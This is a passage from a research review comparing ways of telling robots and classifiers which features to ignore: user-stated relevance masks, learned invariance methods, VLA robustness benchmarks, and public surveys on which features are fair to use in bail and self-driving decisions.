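Clarification more than halved the missed declarations (irrelevant components kept) but did not reduce the wrong declarations (relevant components masked). According to the paper's table caption, clarification improved every measure, but recall fell slightly, from 0.910 to 0.882. The fall is about as large as the measurement uncertainty, so recall may not really have changed. The paper's summary measure, F1, weights precision and recall equally, so its rise from 0.67 to 0.78 obscures the lack of improvement in recall.

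A likely reason is that a vague command leads the model to keep almost everything, whereas a mistaken clarification leads it to drop the wrong features. If the user meant the laptop and GPT-5 wrote "the person", the mask keeps the gripper's position but loses the laptop's, which is about half of what matters. If all the wrong clarifications (23.6% of the total) did this, recall would be 0.88, which matches the table. The match is partly coincidental, because some wrong clarifications would have confused "close" with "away" and left the mask unchanged.

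The perfect recall for clear instructions is encouraging, but it comes from six simple preferences, each about a single feature. If recall had also been perfect in the main experiment, deletion would have removed nothing relevant and should have done well. The masks were probably worse for preferences that combined several features. The researchers also trained the clarified versions on the most accurate of five rounds of rewriting. A robot at home could not select the best round, because it would have no correct answers to compare against.

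### Whose judgement the list expresses

If nobody checks the list, it mostly reflects a language model's estimate, based on its training text, of what people usually want. This is often good enough for hot stoves and laptops. But Peng and colleagues note that text from the internet is biased and does not represent the preferences of people worldwide. Even a perfectly representative model would give the typical answer to a user with unusual preferences.

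Suppose the wooden bowl on the table was a gift from the owner's grandmother. The owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and the model masks the bowl on the assumption that coffee won't damage it. The entropy check would not lead to a question, because the model would not be uncertain. The filter that kept Merker's robot from asking about an apple has the same weakness. A system that asks only when the model is unsure will miss cases in which the model is confident but the user's preference is unusual.

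The developers' judgement also shapes the list, through the prompt. Hwang and colleagues tell GPT-4o to consider horizontal distance for bulky objects such as a person, so the height at which hot coffee passes someone can be left out of the mask unless the user mentions it. This is a sensible default, but the user isn't shown that the developers chose it.

A stronger model would probably not label plain yellow as multicoloured, since that error comes from a lack of competence. The other error comes from missing information about the grandmother, which even a stronger model could get only from the user.

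### Systems from 2026

Newer systems apply the same idea to more capable robots, though they often still rely on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to choose which objects a robot should take into account, then paints the others out of the camera image before it reaches the robot's policy, π0.5. In simulation, adding extra bowls to the scene lowered π0.5's success rate from 85% to 50%, and painting out the irrelevant ones raised it to 69%. In physical tests with toy fruit, painting out irrelevant objects raised the success rate from 0% to 70% for the apple and from 20% to 50% for the pineapple, over ten trials each.

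No user checks these lists, but some of the experiments used the robot's failures to check them. When a robot that pushed objects across a table ran out of time or reported an error, GPT-4o received its previous selection and a note that it had not worked. The robot eventually succeeded in 80% of trials, with the successes spread over three rounds. Liao and colleagues infer that the first selection sometimes left out objects that mattered. Checking for failures is useful for finding physically relevant objects, but it would not help the owner of the bowl, because a robot that drips on the bowl and then delivers the coffee reports a success.

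*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) also replaces distracting objects with background while the robot is working, on the premise that "a language instruction already specifies which objects matter". This premise fails in the example of the can and the drill. *GIFT* (2026) instead uses a language model to infer the person's intention from demonstrations, and applies the result to more than 50 new objects. Two of its stated limitations are that the model may describe the intention too broadly or too narrowly, and that the system can't yet abstain when it is uncertain.

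Real users have the largest role in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, whose system, FLEX, revises its list after every spoken or typed correction. It can add, broaden, or mask a feature. Users can also say explicitly that something is irrelevant, as in the sample input "Ignore what I said about the bowl, just avoid the laptop". If FLEX masks the wrong feature, the user can complain about the resulting behaviour, and FLEX can restore the feature after that correction.

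In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale as before. A version that started from an exhaustive list and only masked features scored between 0.43 and 1.00. When tested alone, the masking step made 4 errors in 105 trials (3.8%). These errors include both features wrongly masked and features wrongly kept, so the rate of wrongly masking features could be lower. It could also be higher with other instructions, since the trials repeated the same seven scenarios.

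Twelve people from a university, five of whom had little or no experience with robots, then corrected a simulated arm over five rounds per task. The participants rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than either alternative, one of which could only add features and the other only mask them. The researchers later combined the participants' typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX had learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

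The corrections were real, but the researchers assigned the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed participants the ideal path next to the robot's. All of these preferences were widely shared, but the researchers report that FLEX's reliance on common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive ones.

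## Benchmark comparisons of user-specified and learned invariance

A list of relevant features from a user or a language model is useful only if the robot couldn't have worked it out from the demonstrations. Many methods try to make the list unnecessary by treating some pattern in the data as a sign that a feature doesn't matter, and each fails when its pattern is misleading.

### Altered images and self-supervised encoders

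With random image augmentation, an engineer crops, blurs or recolours the training images and keeps the recorded actions. Domain randomisation does the same in a simulator, where the engineer can also vary the lighting and textures. In both methods, the engineer assumes that the changes never affect the correct action, for any task or user, rather than looking for irrelevant features. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, augmenting a randomly picked feature did worse than augmenting the right one, but engineers normally pick changes they expect to be harmless.

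A self-supervised encoder is a network that learns to summarise images without labels. One such encoder, BYOL, learns to give the same summary to two altered copies of an image, so it also relies on the engineer's assumption. A variational autoencoder learns summaries from which it can rebuild the image. *TransMASK* points out that this rewards keeping irrelevant details, because the rebuilt image must include the tablecloth as well as the mug. Other encoders learn from actions; CLASS, for example, gives similar summaries to moments that come before similar movements.

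*Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) compared several encoders under new lighting and with two distracting objects, a red book and a toy tower. The paper's own encoder produced the most successes. A general-purpose encoder sometimes kept a larger share of its original success rate, but that rate was much lower, so a small relative loss doesn't necessarily mean the robot performs better.

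### Searching for the causes of the expert's actions

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows that extra information can make a policy worse. In its example, a network learns to drive by copying a person, and its camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't start braking. The paper also cites an earlier driving experiment in which a network that saw the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't, but had about twice as many collisions.

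Their remedy is to train a policy for every possible relevance mask and then find out which one works. With n features there are 2ⁿ masks, or about a billion for the 30 features they used in the video game Pong. A single network can represent all of these policies if it receives the mask as an input:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where X is the list of features, G is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. To choose G, the system either runs some of the policies and compares their scores, or asks an expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. On two simple control problems, trial runs found the correct mask within tens of episodes. Expert queries also helped there, but they were ineffective on three Atari games.

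In these queries, the expert provides actions rather than judgements about features. An expert who said that the dashboard light doesn't matter would rule out half the masks with one answer. Giving such an answer would have been difficult in the Atari games, because the features came from a network and had no names. The method also needs each feature to describe one thing. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the features of one control problem, the results got worse.

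Later methods require less interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with policies that repeat their previous action. The researchers knew which feature was the nuisance, so they needed neither trials nor an expert. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm never masks a feature that influences the expert, but they tested it on only two simple control problems.

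Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, use only recorded demonstrations, which must come from at least two environments. Their network splits each observation into a part that all the environments share and a part specific to each one, and the policy receives only the shared part. A classifier learns to predict the environment from the shared part, while the encoder learns to make the classifier as uncertain as possible. If one kitchen has a wooden table and the other a marble one, the classifier could identify the kitchen from the table's material, so the encoder learns to leave the material out of the shared part.

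In one test, Bica and colleagues used hospital records to predict when doctors put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. They added an artificial variable that matched the doctors' decision 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 80% in the test environment. Their method predicted the decision with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for plain imitation, which copies the demonstrated actions, and 79.4% for the best of the other methods.

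The method assumes that relevant features have the same distribution in every environment. If one kitchen keeps its mugs on a high shelf and the other keeps them on the counter, a mug's height also indicates which kitchen it is in. Training then encourages the encoder to discard the height, although the robot can't pick up the mug without it.

### A mask learned from demonstrations

The method in *TransMASK* needs neither a second environment nor trial runs. It multiplies the list of features s by a square matrix M of learned weights and gives the policy the result, z = Ms. The only training objective is to copy the demonstrated actions a, by minimising

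½ ‖π(Ms) − a‖².

The weights in each row of M sum to one, so any weight on a distractor leaves less for everything else. If the distractor moves while the expert keeps reaching for the green block, weight on the distractor makes the predictions worse, and training shifts that weight to the block. The trained mask is the same for every scene, and it requires features that are already separate, for instance as a bounding box for each object.

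In three simulated tasks, a robot had to move or rotate one block or cube among four distractors. The learned mask gave the best results on the original table. On a marble table with changing lights, it beat the alternatives in every case but one, where CLASS was slightly ahead. Success still fell by at least 45% for every method, partly because the policy also received general image features that the mask didn't completely suppress. The reported improvement over the baselines in new surroundings is 30% or more in the abstract but about 9% in the introduction.

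CLASS and another baseline, VINN, were trained on demonstrations from both tables. This helped them on the marble table but left them with half as many demonstrations of the original scene, so the comparison on that scene favoured the mask. More importantly, the distractors' positions varied independently of the target's, so the demonstrations already contained the evidence that the method needs.

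### A cup that always stands beside a bowl

Without that variation, the problem can't be solved from the data. Suppose that in every demonstration a bowl stands 10 cm to the left of the cup that the person picks up. We can consider three rules for where to reach, with positions measured in centimetres along the table.

| Rule | Training scene: cup at 35, bowl at 25 | New scene: cup at 40, bowl at 60 |
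|---|---|---|
| Reach for the cup | 35 | 40 |
| Reach 10 cm to the right of the bowl | 35 | 70 |
| Average the two | 35 | 55 |

All three rules fit every training scene, but only the first picks up the cup in the new scene. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the general argument for linear policies. Let D be the matrix of training observations and W* the correct weights. If the bowl's position can be calculated from the cup's, there are non-zero weights V for which DV = 0. Then D(W* + V) = DW*, so the wrong weights W* + V produce the same actions in training. Once the bowl moves independently, DV is no longer zero and the actions differ. More demonstrations with the bowl in its usual place add rows to D but don't resolve the ambiguity.

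None of the learned methods solves this problem. Cropping or recolouring the image leaves the bowl beside the cup. If the bowl is beside the cup in both of Bica's kitchens, it doesn't indicate which kitchen the robot is in, so training doesn't push the encoder to discard it. De Haan's system would train one policy that follows the cup and another that follows the bowl, but would need a trial or an expert to choose between them. TransMASK favours whichever feature predicts the action with less noise, which could be the bowl if the gripper often hides the cup from the camera.

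Moving the bowl in a few demonstrations would show the policy which object matters, and so would saying "the cup". Causal confusion also occurs in recent, large networks. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) observes that each known kind of causal confusion has so far needed either its own fix or costly queries to an expert, and that no fix has been shown to work on another kind.

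Dai and colleagues also say that the number of demonstrations a robot needs grows exponentially with the number of features, but their own formula doesn't support this. It gives a total variance in the learned weights proportional to d/N for d features and N demonstrations, so N needs to grow only in proportion to d. Fewer features still mean fewer demonstrations, but the reduction is smaller than they suggest.

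### How CIVIL uses markers and speech

In CIVIL, people indicate which objects matter while they teach. Before demonstrating a task, a person sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects, and a camera reads the markers' positions. During the demonstration, the person also names objects aloud, as in "pick up the cup". A vision model draws boxes around the named and marked objects, and the system blacks out the rest of the image.

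The network then learns two kinds of features from the masked images. The first kind is trained to reproduce the marker positions. The second captures whatever else inside the boxes helps predict the person's actions, such as whether a light is on. Image-editing software also paints over the markers so that the robot doesn't learn to depend on seeing them.

A robot at work has no markers or speech to guide it, so a second network learns to extract the same features from ordinary images. If y is the full image, y′ the masked one and x the position of the robot's arm, this network c minimises

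Σ ‖f(x, y′) − c(x, y)‖²,

where f is the first network, now fixed. This step can bring the bowl back. If the bowl stands beside the cup in every full image, c can infer the cup's position from the bowl and still match f perfectly. To prevent this, the person can supply what the paper calls play data, which are extra scenes with objects marked and named but no demonstration. CIVIL therefore still benefits from varied scenes, but varying them is cheaper because nobody has to perform the task in each one.

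Because users of CIVIL specify what matters, any object they forget is treated as irrelevant. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that the robot could remind people.

### The simulated tasks

The researchers compared CIVIL with five alternatives on a simulated robot arm: plain imitation, BYOL, VIOLA (which focuses on detected objects), a version of VIOLA that uses only the objects a person has indicated, and an encoder based on CLIP (a model that matches images with text). They trained each method ten times on each dataset and tested it on 100 scenes per run. An expert, not an ordinary user, specified the relevant objects.

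In the first task, the robot had to pick up a red block that had appeared only on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations. When trained with CIVIL on 120 demonstrations, it picked up the block over 80% of the time in those areas and almost always in the middle. With the alternative methods, it succeeded more than 50% of the time in the familiar areas but less than 20% in the middle. In the hardest task, the robot had to stack a block on a blue or a pink one depending on whether a light was on, and CIVIL again did significantly better than every alternative.

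The result was different in the second task, where the robot had to open a drawer if the light was on and slide a door if it was off. CIVIL learned this from 40 demonstrations and significantly outperformed BYOL, CLIP and both versions of VIOLA, but plain imitation also did well. Dai and colleagues attribute plain imitation's performance to its smaller set of features.

The data suggest two further explanations. The irrelevant objects were placed at random, so none consistently appeared with the light, and ordinary demonstrations were enough to show that the light mattered. This was also the only task without play data. In the other two, CIVIL received as many extra marked scenes as it had demonstrations. BYOL could use the images from these scenes, but the other alternatives could not use the scenes at all. Some of CIVIL's advantage in the middle of the table may therefore come from training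 on more positions, and not only from the information about which block mattered.

### Tests on a real robot

The real-robot experiments were more like the cup-and-bowl example, because the researchers deliberately paired irrelevant objects with relevant ones in the demonstrations. In a cooking task, a tomato can was always present when the robot had to stir vegetables, and a sauce bottle was always present when it had to scoop meat. In another task, a yellow cup always stood behind the button that the robot had to press. An expert gave 20 demonstrations of each task, except the button task, which had 10. During testing, the paired objects no longer always appeared together.

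In the real-robot tests, CIVIL had a significantly higher success rate on all four tasks than either the version of VIOLA that uses the objects a person has indicated or FiLM, which adjusts the robot's visual features according to a spoken instruction. Both alternatives used human input, so these tests didn't include a method that learns invariance by itself.

VIOLA's result shows that performance depends heavily on how a system uses the user's answer. Although it had information about the relevant objects, VIOLA succeeded less than 15% of the time on every task. Dai and colleagues suggest that it also used features of the whole image, and that its object detector often lost track of objects once the gripper touched them. CIVIL, by contrast, needs the detector only during training.

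### Ten people with five minutes each

In the user study, ten university students taught the robot to pick up a cup and place it under a coffee machine. After five minutes of practice, each student had five minutes to teach with markers and speech and five minutes to teach by demonstration alone, with the order of the two methods varied. Attaching the markers took less than 15 seconds. On average, students gave about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech and about 11 without.

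The researchers pooled all participants' demonstrations and sampled about seven minutes of teaching from each condition, which came to 13 demonstrations with the extra information and 15 without. They trained three policies on each sample and tested them in nine scenes. CIVIL brought the cup to the machine in more than 77% of trials, compared with about 40% for plain imitation. Participants also rated the markers and speech as intuitive and easy to combine with the task.

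This study is the most direct evidence that a few words and stickers can help training more than the extra demonstrations people could have given in the same time. But eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before, and the comparison was with plain imitation, not a learned-invariance method. The percentages are approximate because there were only 27 trials per condition. The researchers also pooled the demonstrations, so the study can't show how often one person's choice of objects would have been good enough to train a robot.

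The markers identified what was relevant and also gave the robot exact positions to learn from, which Dai and colleagues credit with making it more precise. Plain imitation failed to pick up the cup in 48% of trials and CIVIL in 15%, although the cup always started in the same place. Some of the improvement may have come from better measurements, which a user who just said "ignore the sugar box" would not provide. A third group that named objects without using markers would have separated the effect of better measurements from the effect of knowing what was relevant.

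### What still disturbs current robot policies

The best robot policies today are much larger than the ones in these comparisons. A *vision-language-action policy* builds on a network trained on images and text, and turns a camera image and an instruction into movements. If such policies already ignored the features most users consider irrelevant, there would be little need to ask users which features to ignore.

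*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests this in simulation by changing one aspect of familiar tasks at a time. According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark has 10,030 variants, and the official procedure allows training only on the standard, unchanged demonstrations. The table shows success rates (%) for OpenVLA-OFT and w²VLA, a newer policy from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

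| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | w²VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 93.3 | 87.5 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5 | 88.6 |
| Image noise | 75.8 | 88.1 |
| Layout of objects | 74.2 | 67.3 |
| Camera position | 56.4 | 9.8 |

w²VLA succeeds 88.6% of the time with nothing changed. Changing the background or lighting barely affects it, but moving the camera almost disables it. OpenVLA-OFT is weakest when the arm starts in a different position, succeeding only 31.9% of the time. The strongest policies have improved on this. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% for changed starting positions and 87.8% over all the changes, the latter 2.1 points better than π0.5, but says its method doesn't resolve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects.

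*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) also applies a learned-invariance method to these large policies, training a policy to predict future features that don't depend on the visual setting. The method did best of those compared when the camera moved (68.4%) or the image was noisy (68.7%). It isn't designed for changes in the instruction or the robot's starting position, and those changes still caused failures.

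These results suggest that asking users what to ignore would help least with the changes that policies handle worst. Users can easily say that the background shouldn't matter, but the better policies already cope with most new backgrounds. Users would also say that the camera's position shouldn't matter, since moving the camera doesn't move the mug. But the robot has to take the viewpoint into account to work out where the mug is, and it can't learn to do that from a relevance mask.

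*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. Seven policies were tested with 22 kinds of disturbance, and their success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Many of the disturbances, such as covering part of the camera's view or delaying the robot's movements, remove something the robot needs, so they don't test whether it ignores irrelevant features. Adding distracting objects does test this, and the policies kept 78% of their original success rate on average. Adding competing text to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to almost zero, while five of the others kept 60–73% of theirs.

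The two benchmarks give different results for lighting. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 loses 0.8 points when the lighting changes, but Chen and colleagues found that it lost almost a quarter of its success when they changed the brightness or added shadows. Their changes may have been harsher. However, some policies lost about a third of their success under a mild disturbance and no more under a strong one, so something else about the disturbed runs may have contributed. Researchers who say that a robot "ignores lighting" should therefore specify which test they used.

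### Invariances chosen by designers

Engineers can remove some of this sensitivity by deciding for everyone what the robot should ignore, but *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. In its simulations, a coloured spotlight could reduce a small robot policy's success rate from as much as 89% to zero. Training on randomly recoloured images seemed to solve the problem, with the retrained policy succeeding 93.2% of the time on one set of tasks under the same kind of attack.

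The policy had become robust by ignoring colour, and it still succeeded on up to 90.5% of tasks when the images were in black and white. The researchers then asked a real arm to pick up either the red or the blue of two otherwise identical balls. Policies trained on recoloured images succeeded at most 48.8% of the time, about the rate expected from picking a ball at random. The original policy, without any protection, succeeded 78.8% of the time.

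Watanabe and colleagues fixed this by keeping the hue of every image constant and varying only its saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Success rose to 95.0% on the coloured balls and to 88.8% under the spotlight. This rule is better but still general, so it might not work for someone who wants the dark blue mug and not the light blue one, because the policy is trained to ignore many differences in brightness.

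*In-Context Robot Learning Made Simple* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that watches a video of a person doing a new task and then does the task itself. The video doesn't show which of its details matter, so the researchers specified them. The robot should follow the type of action, the choice of object, the order of steps and the way the person holds things. It should ignore small differences in where objects stand, the person's appearance and speed, and the lighting, background and clutter.

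*Cross-group pairing* built these choices into the training data. It paired human videos with robot demonstrations from slightly rearranged scenes as well as from the same scene, so the robot couldn't succeed by copying where the person's hand went. This required no new recordings. The table compares success rates with and without cross-group pairing.

| Change between the video and the robot's scene | With cross-group pairing | Without |
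|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 80% |
| Target object moved | 79% | 51% |
| Different lighting | 78% | 73% |
| Different background | 79% | 71% |
| Extra clutter | 75% | 66% |
| Different hand appearance | 77% | 78% |

The largest gain is for moved objects, the feature that the pairing varies most directly. Without the pairing, the robot moved towards where the object had been in the video.

Features that matter also need to vary in the training data. When Li and colleagues showed each training object held in only one way, the robot copied the person's grip on a test object about 49% of the time, compared with 82% when the training data included different grips. A similar restriction on the order of steps hardly affected how well the robot copied that order. So even a designer who knows which features should matter may have to collect demonstrations that vary them.

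Nobody asked users about either list. The researchers accept that some people may want the robot to match the speed in the video, and say they treat speed as irrelevant only for this study. The owner of a robot that pours hot soup, for example, might well consider speed relevant.

### What each approach needs

The methods are hard to rank because they use different resources. Some use varied data instead of the user's time, and others use a simulator or the designer's judgement.

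| Approach | User's effort beyond demonstrations | Labels or prepared features | Varied data | Image editor or simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | None | Designer's choice of harmless changes | Not required | Simple image filters |
| BYOL | None | None | Many unlabelled images | Simple image filters |
| De Haan and colleagues | Answers about actions, unless the robot can score trial runs | Separate features | Not required | Somewhere to run trials |
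| Bica and colleagues | None | Environment of each demonstration | At least two environments | Not required |
| *TransMASK* | None | Separate features, such as object boxes | Irrelevant features must vary | Not required |
| CIVIL | Under 15 seconds for markers, plus speech | Marker positions and object boxes | Extra marked scenes help | Must hide markers and mask images |
| Peng and colleagues | One judgement per diagnosed failure | List of features | Not required | Must change one feature at a time |
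| Cross-group pairing | None | Designer's lists of what to follow and ignore | Rearranged scenes | Not required |

Several obvious comparisons are missing from these studies. CIVIL and TransMASK come from the same laboratory at Virginia Tech, but the TransMASK experiments didn't include CIVIL. The CIVIL experiments included BYOL only in simulation, where an expert supplied the human input, and didn't include the methods of de Haan or Bica. Peng and colleagues' laboratory study included no learned-invariance method. Clarify was compared with Group DRO on image classifiers, and only Group DRO received the subgroup labels.

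The comparison that would matter most to a robot's owner would give two groups the same five minutes. One group would name the relevant objects, and the other would move the bowl, the sugar box and the coffee jar between demonstrations before a method such as TransMASK learned the mask. CIVIL's study gave its plain-imitation group time to move the objects but did not instruct them to, and it did not train a learned mask that could have benefited from the variation.

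## Surveys of which features people say should not count

The studies of robots and classifiers had at most a few hundred participants, and many assigned people a goal or a preference. Researchers who survey the public reach more people and leave them free to disagree with one another. They ask much the same question, whether a feature should count, but about other decisions, such as whether to release a defendant or which route to drive.

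A survey can measure which features people ignore when they choose for themselves, which they want a system to ignore, or which they would want it to ignore if they knew the consequences. These can differ. For example, someone may never look at a mug's colour and tell a robot to ignore it too, then change their mind on learning that only the blue mugs are safe in the microwave.

### Which facts about a defendant are fair to use

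Some American courts use a program called COMPAS, which uses a long questionnaire to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues asked 576 people whether it was fair to use ten kinds of information from this questionnaire in bail decisions. 196 of them were experienced workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. The other 380 came from a panel that roughly matched the US population in gender, education and politics. The table shows how the 196 workers answered, leaving out those who chose the midpoint of the scale.

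| Information | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
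| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Nearly everyone agreed about the current charges and the defendant's own record. On each of the other eight features, between 21% and 44% took the opposite side from the largest group, and the panel agreed even less than the workers did. A court has to apply one rule to everyone, including people who disagree with it, but a household robot can ask its owner. These figures suggest that it should, because a default based on the majority view would often be wrong for the individual.

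The researchers also asked people to rate each feature on eight properties, such as whether it was relevant, private, reliably measurable or a cause of breaching bail. Using only these ratings, a single statistical model predicted with 88% accuracy whether a worker would call a feature fair. Guessing the majority answer for each feature would have been right about 72% of the time, so the ratings help explain why individuals differ. Relevance had the largest effect, with each extra point on its seven-point scale multiplying the odds of a "fair" answer by about 2.5.

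Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason alike about fairness but disagree about the facts, particularly about what causes what. If they are right, better information could settle many of the disagreements. But people could also be rating a feature's properties to fit a fairness judgment they have already made. Someone who dislikes judging defendants by their school grades, for example, may call the grades irrelevant for that reason. The researchers found that asking about fairness barely changed how people rated the properties, which rules out an effect of the question but not of opinions people already held.

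### What it costs to leave features out

A feature that is unfair to use in court can still predict the outcome, so excluding it can reduce accuracy, whereas a kitchen robot loses nothing by ignoring a colour its owner doesn't care about. In a second paper from 2018, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues measured how much accuracy would be lost by excluding the features people considered unfair. For each feature, 200 Mechanical Turk workers said whether its use was fair. The features came from two datasets, one with nine facts about defendants in Florida and the other with 30 facts about people the New York police had stopped.

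The paper scores a set of features F by the share of people who accept every feature in it:

fairness(F) = |⋂ U_f| / |U|,

where U is everyone asked, U_f is the group that accepts feature f, and the intersection runs over all the features in F. One objection to one feature is enough to count a person against the whole set. If 90% of people accept each of five features, anywhere from 50% to 90% accept all five, depending on whether the same people object each time.

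The researchers trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible sets of the Florida features. Adding the number of earlier offences, which most people accept, improved accuracy a great deal. Adding other widely accepted features, such as the description of the charge, improved it only slightly. Adding age, which predicts reoffending well but which many people reject, improved it sharply again. On both sets of records, some loss of accuracy was unavoidable if most people were to accept every feature used.

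This loss doesn't make people's declarations wrong, since someone may understand that age predicts reoffending and still want the court to ignore it. The widely accepted feature sets also produced more equal error rates for white and non-white people, because those features correlated little with race. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere, since people may accept a feature closely linked to race.

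### How answers change with information

The same workers also said whether each feature would be fair to use if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made one group more likely than another to be falsely labelled high-risk. More people accepted a feature if it raised accuracy, and far fewer did if it led to unequal errors, but the ranking of the features stayed about the same. Very conservative workers accepted more features than very liberal ones, and unequal errors lowered acceptance more among the very liberal workers.

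*Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) reports an earlier survey of 100 workers by the same team. In that survey, 21% called it fair to use race, rising to 42% if race made the prediction more accurate. For gender, the share rose from 26% to 55%.

Asking someone the same question again with a new fact added hints that the answer should change. In the 2018 survey, the researchers also discarded the few workers (under 5%) whose answers were anomalous, including people who accepted a feature only if it increased inequality. As a result, nobody left in the data could go from rejecting a feature to accepting it on learning that it increased inequality, but too few workers were excluded to account for a large shift.

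Nyarko and colleagues avoided the first problem by randomly giving different people different information. They asked 1,009 US adults, a sample representative in age, sex and ethnicity, to choose between two tools for assessing defendants, one that ignored race and one that took it into account. Half of the participants answered the same question about gender instead.

Among people who received no further information, 90% preferred the tool that ignored race and 65% the tool that ignored gender. Others first read a short summary of an expert argument. For race, the argument was that police often arrest black men for minor violations and let white men go, so three earlier arrests indicate less danger when the defendant is black. On this argument, a tool that ignores race would overestimate the risk that black defendants pose. After reading the summary, people on average had no clear preference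 (p < .001 for the change on race, p = .048 for gender). In separate samples, 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers shifted by similar amounts.

Many people seem to want the system to ignore race because they expect its use to harm black defendants. In another condition, some participants learned that the tool using race would release fewer black defendants. They answered almost exactly like participants who were given no such information, apparently because people already assumed this.

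Only 126 people received no information and 120 read the summary, so each comparison has about 60 people per group. An average near zero doesn't show that individuals were indifferent, because people who strongly favour one tool may offset those who strongly favour the other. The summary gave one side of the argument, ending with the claim that the race-blind tool "discriminates on the basis of race", so it may have persuaded people as well as informed them.

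When participants saw how many defendants of each group the two tools would release, instead of the expert argument, support for using race rose with the share of black defendants released but never reached the level that followed the argument. Nyarko and colleagues suggest that the argument's examples were easier to relate to. Some participants may also have objected to a trade-off in the numbers, because the race-blind tool always released half of each group and a tool that released more black defendants also released fewer white ones. The paper also describes a 2020 survey by Harrison and colleagues, in which people generally preferred a race-blind tool even when it led to unequal accuracy or unequal rates of bail.

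Participants in a hiring experiment by Rabinovitch, Vu and Shalvi frequently avoided learning a candidate's gender or race, although they knew that this would make their decisions more biased and less accurate (Amsterdam School of Economics, *bias is not colour blind*, 2025). The researchers wanted to test whether people do this to protect their social image. If so, what people say about race or gender may partly reflect how they want to appear. A robot's owner has less reason to worry about appearances when telling it to ignore the colour of a mug.

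### Adding an option to treat people equally

The wording of a question can change the answer as much as new information does. In the Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018, visitors to a website made about 40 million decisions about self-driving cars that could not avoid killing someone. Each decision was a choice between two accidents whose victims differed in characteristics such as number, age, gender and social status. The researchers estimated how much each characteristic affected whom people spared, and found preferences for saving the young, women and people of higher status, among other preferences. But visitors had no way to say that a characteristic should not count.

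In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom into two groups. One group had to say whether a car should kill men to save women or kill women to save men, while the other could also choose to treat their lives equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save the women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

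The 87.7% may reflect only how people break a tie when they have to, rather than a strong preference. Gender had only a weak effect in the Moral Machine, where the accidents differed in other ways too.

In their published reply, Awad and colleagues object that the third option was more attractive partly because it left out the word "kill". They point out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" describes the same policy. Bigman and Gray had tried to address this in a second study of 843 people, in which the third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature. Most people still chose it for gender, fitness and status, but for half of the questions, the share choosing equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. Some of that drop may come from differences between the samples, since only the first was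 roughly representative.

The reply adds evidence from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors. After making their 13 decisions, they could set a slider for each characteristic, where the midpoint meant that the characteristic should make no difference. The table compares the three methods.

| Characteristic | Moral Machine choices | Question with an option to ignore it | Most common slider answer |
|---|---|---|---|
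| Gender | Weak preference for women | 92.6% would ignore it | Equal treatment |
| Fitness | Weak preference for the fit | 88.8% would ignore it | Equal treatment |
| Social status | Preference for higher status | 84.7% would ignore it | Equal treatment |
| Age | Strong preference for the young | About 80% would treat ages equally | Save the young |
| Obeying the law | Strong preference for the law-abiding | 53.1% would save the law-abiding | Save the law-abiding |

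(The figure for age comes from Bigman and Gray's first study, and the other percentages come from their second.)

People's choices favoured one status group, but when they could say that the car should ignore status, they did. For age, even the two methods that allowed equal treatment gave different results. The sliders may understate how much people want equal treatment, because each one started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices and the midpoint had no label. Bigman and Gray's question may overstate it, because equal treatment is the respectable answer.

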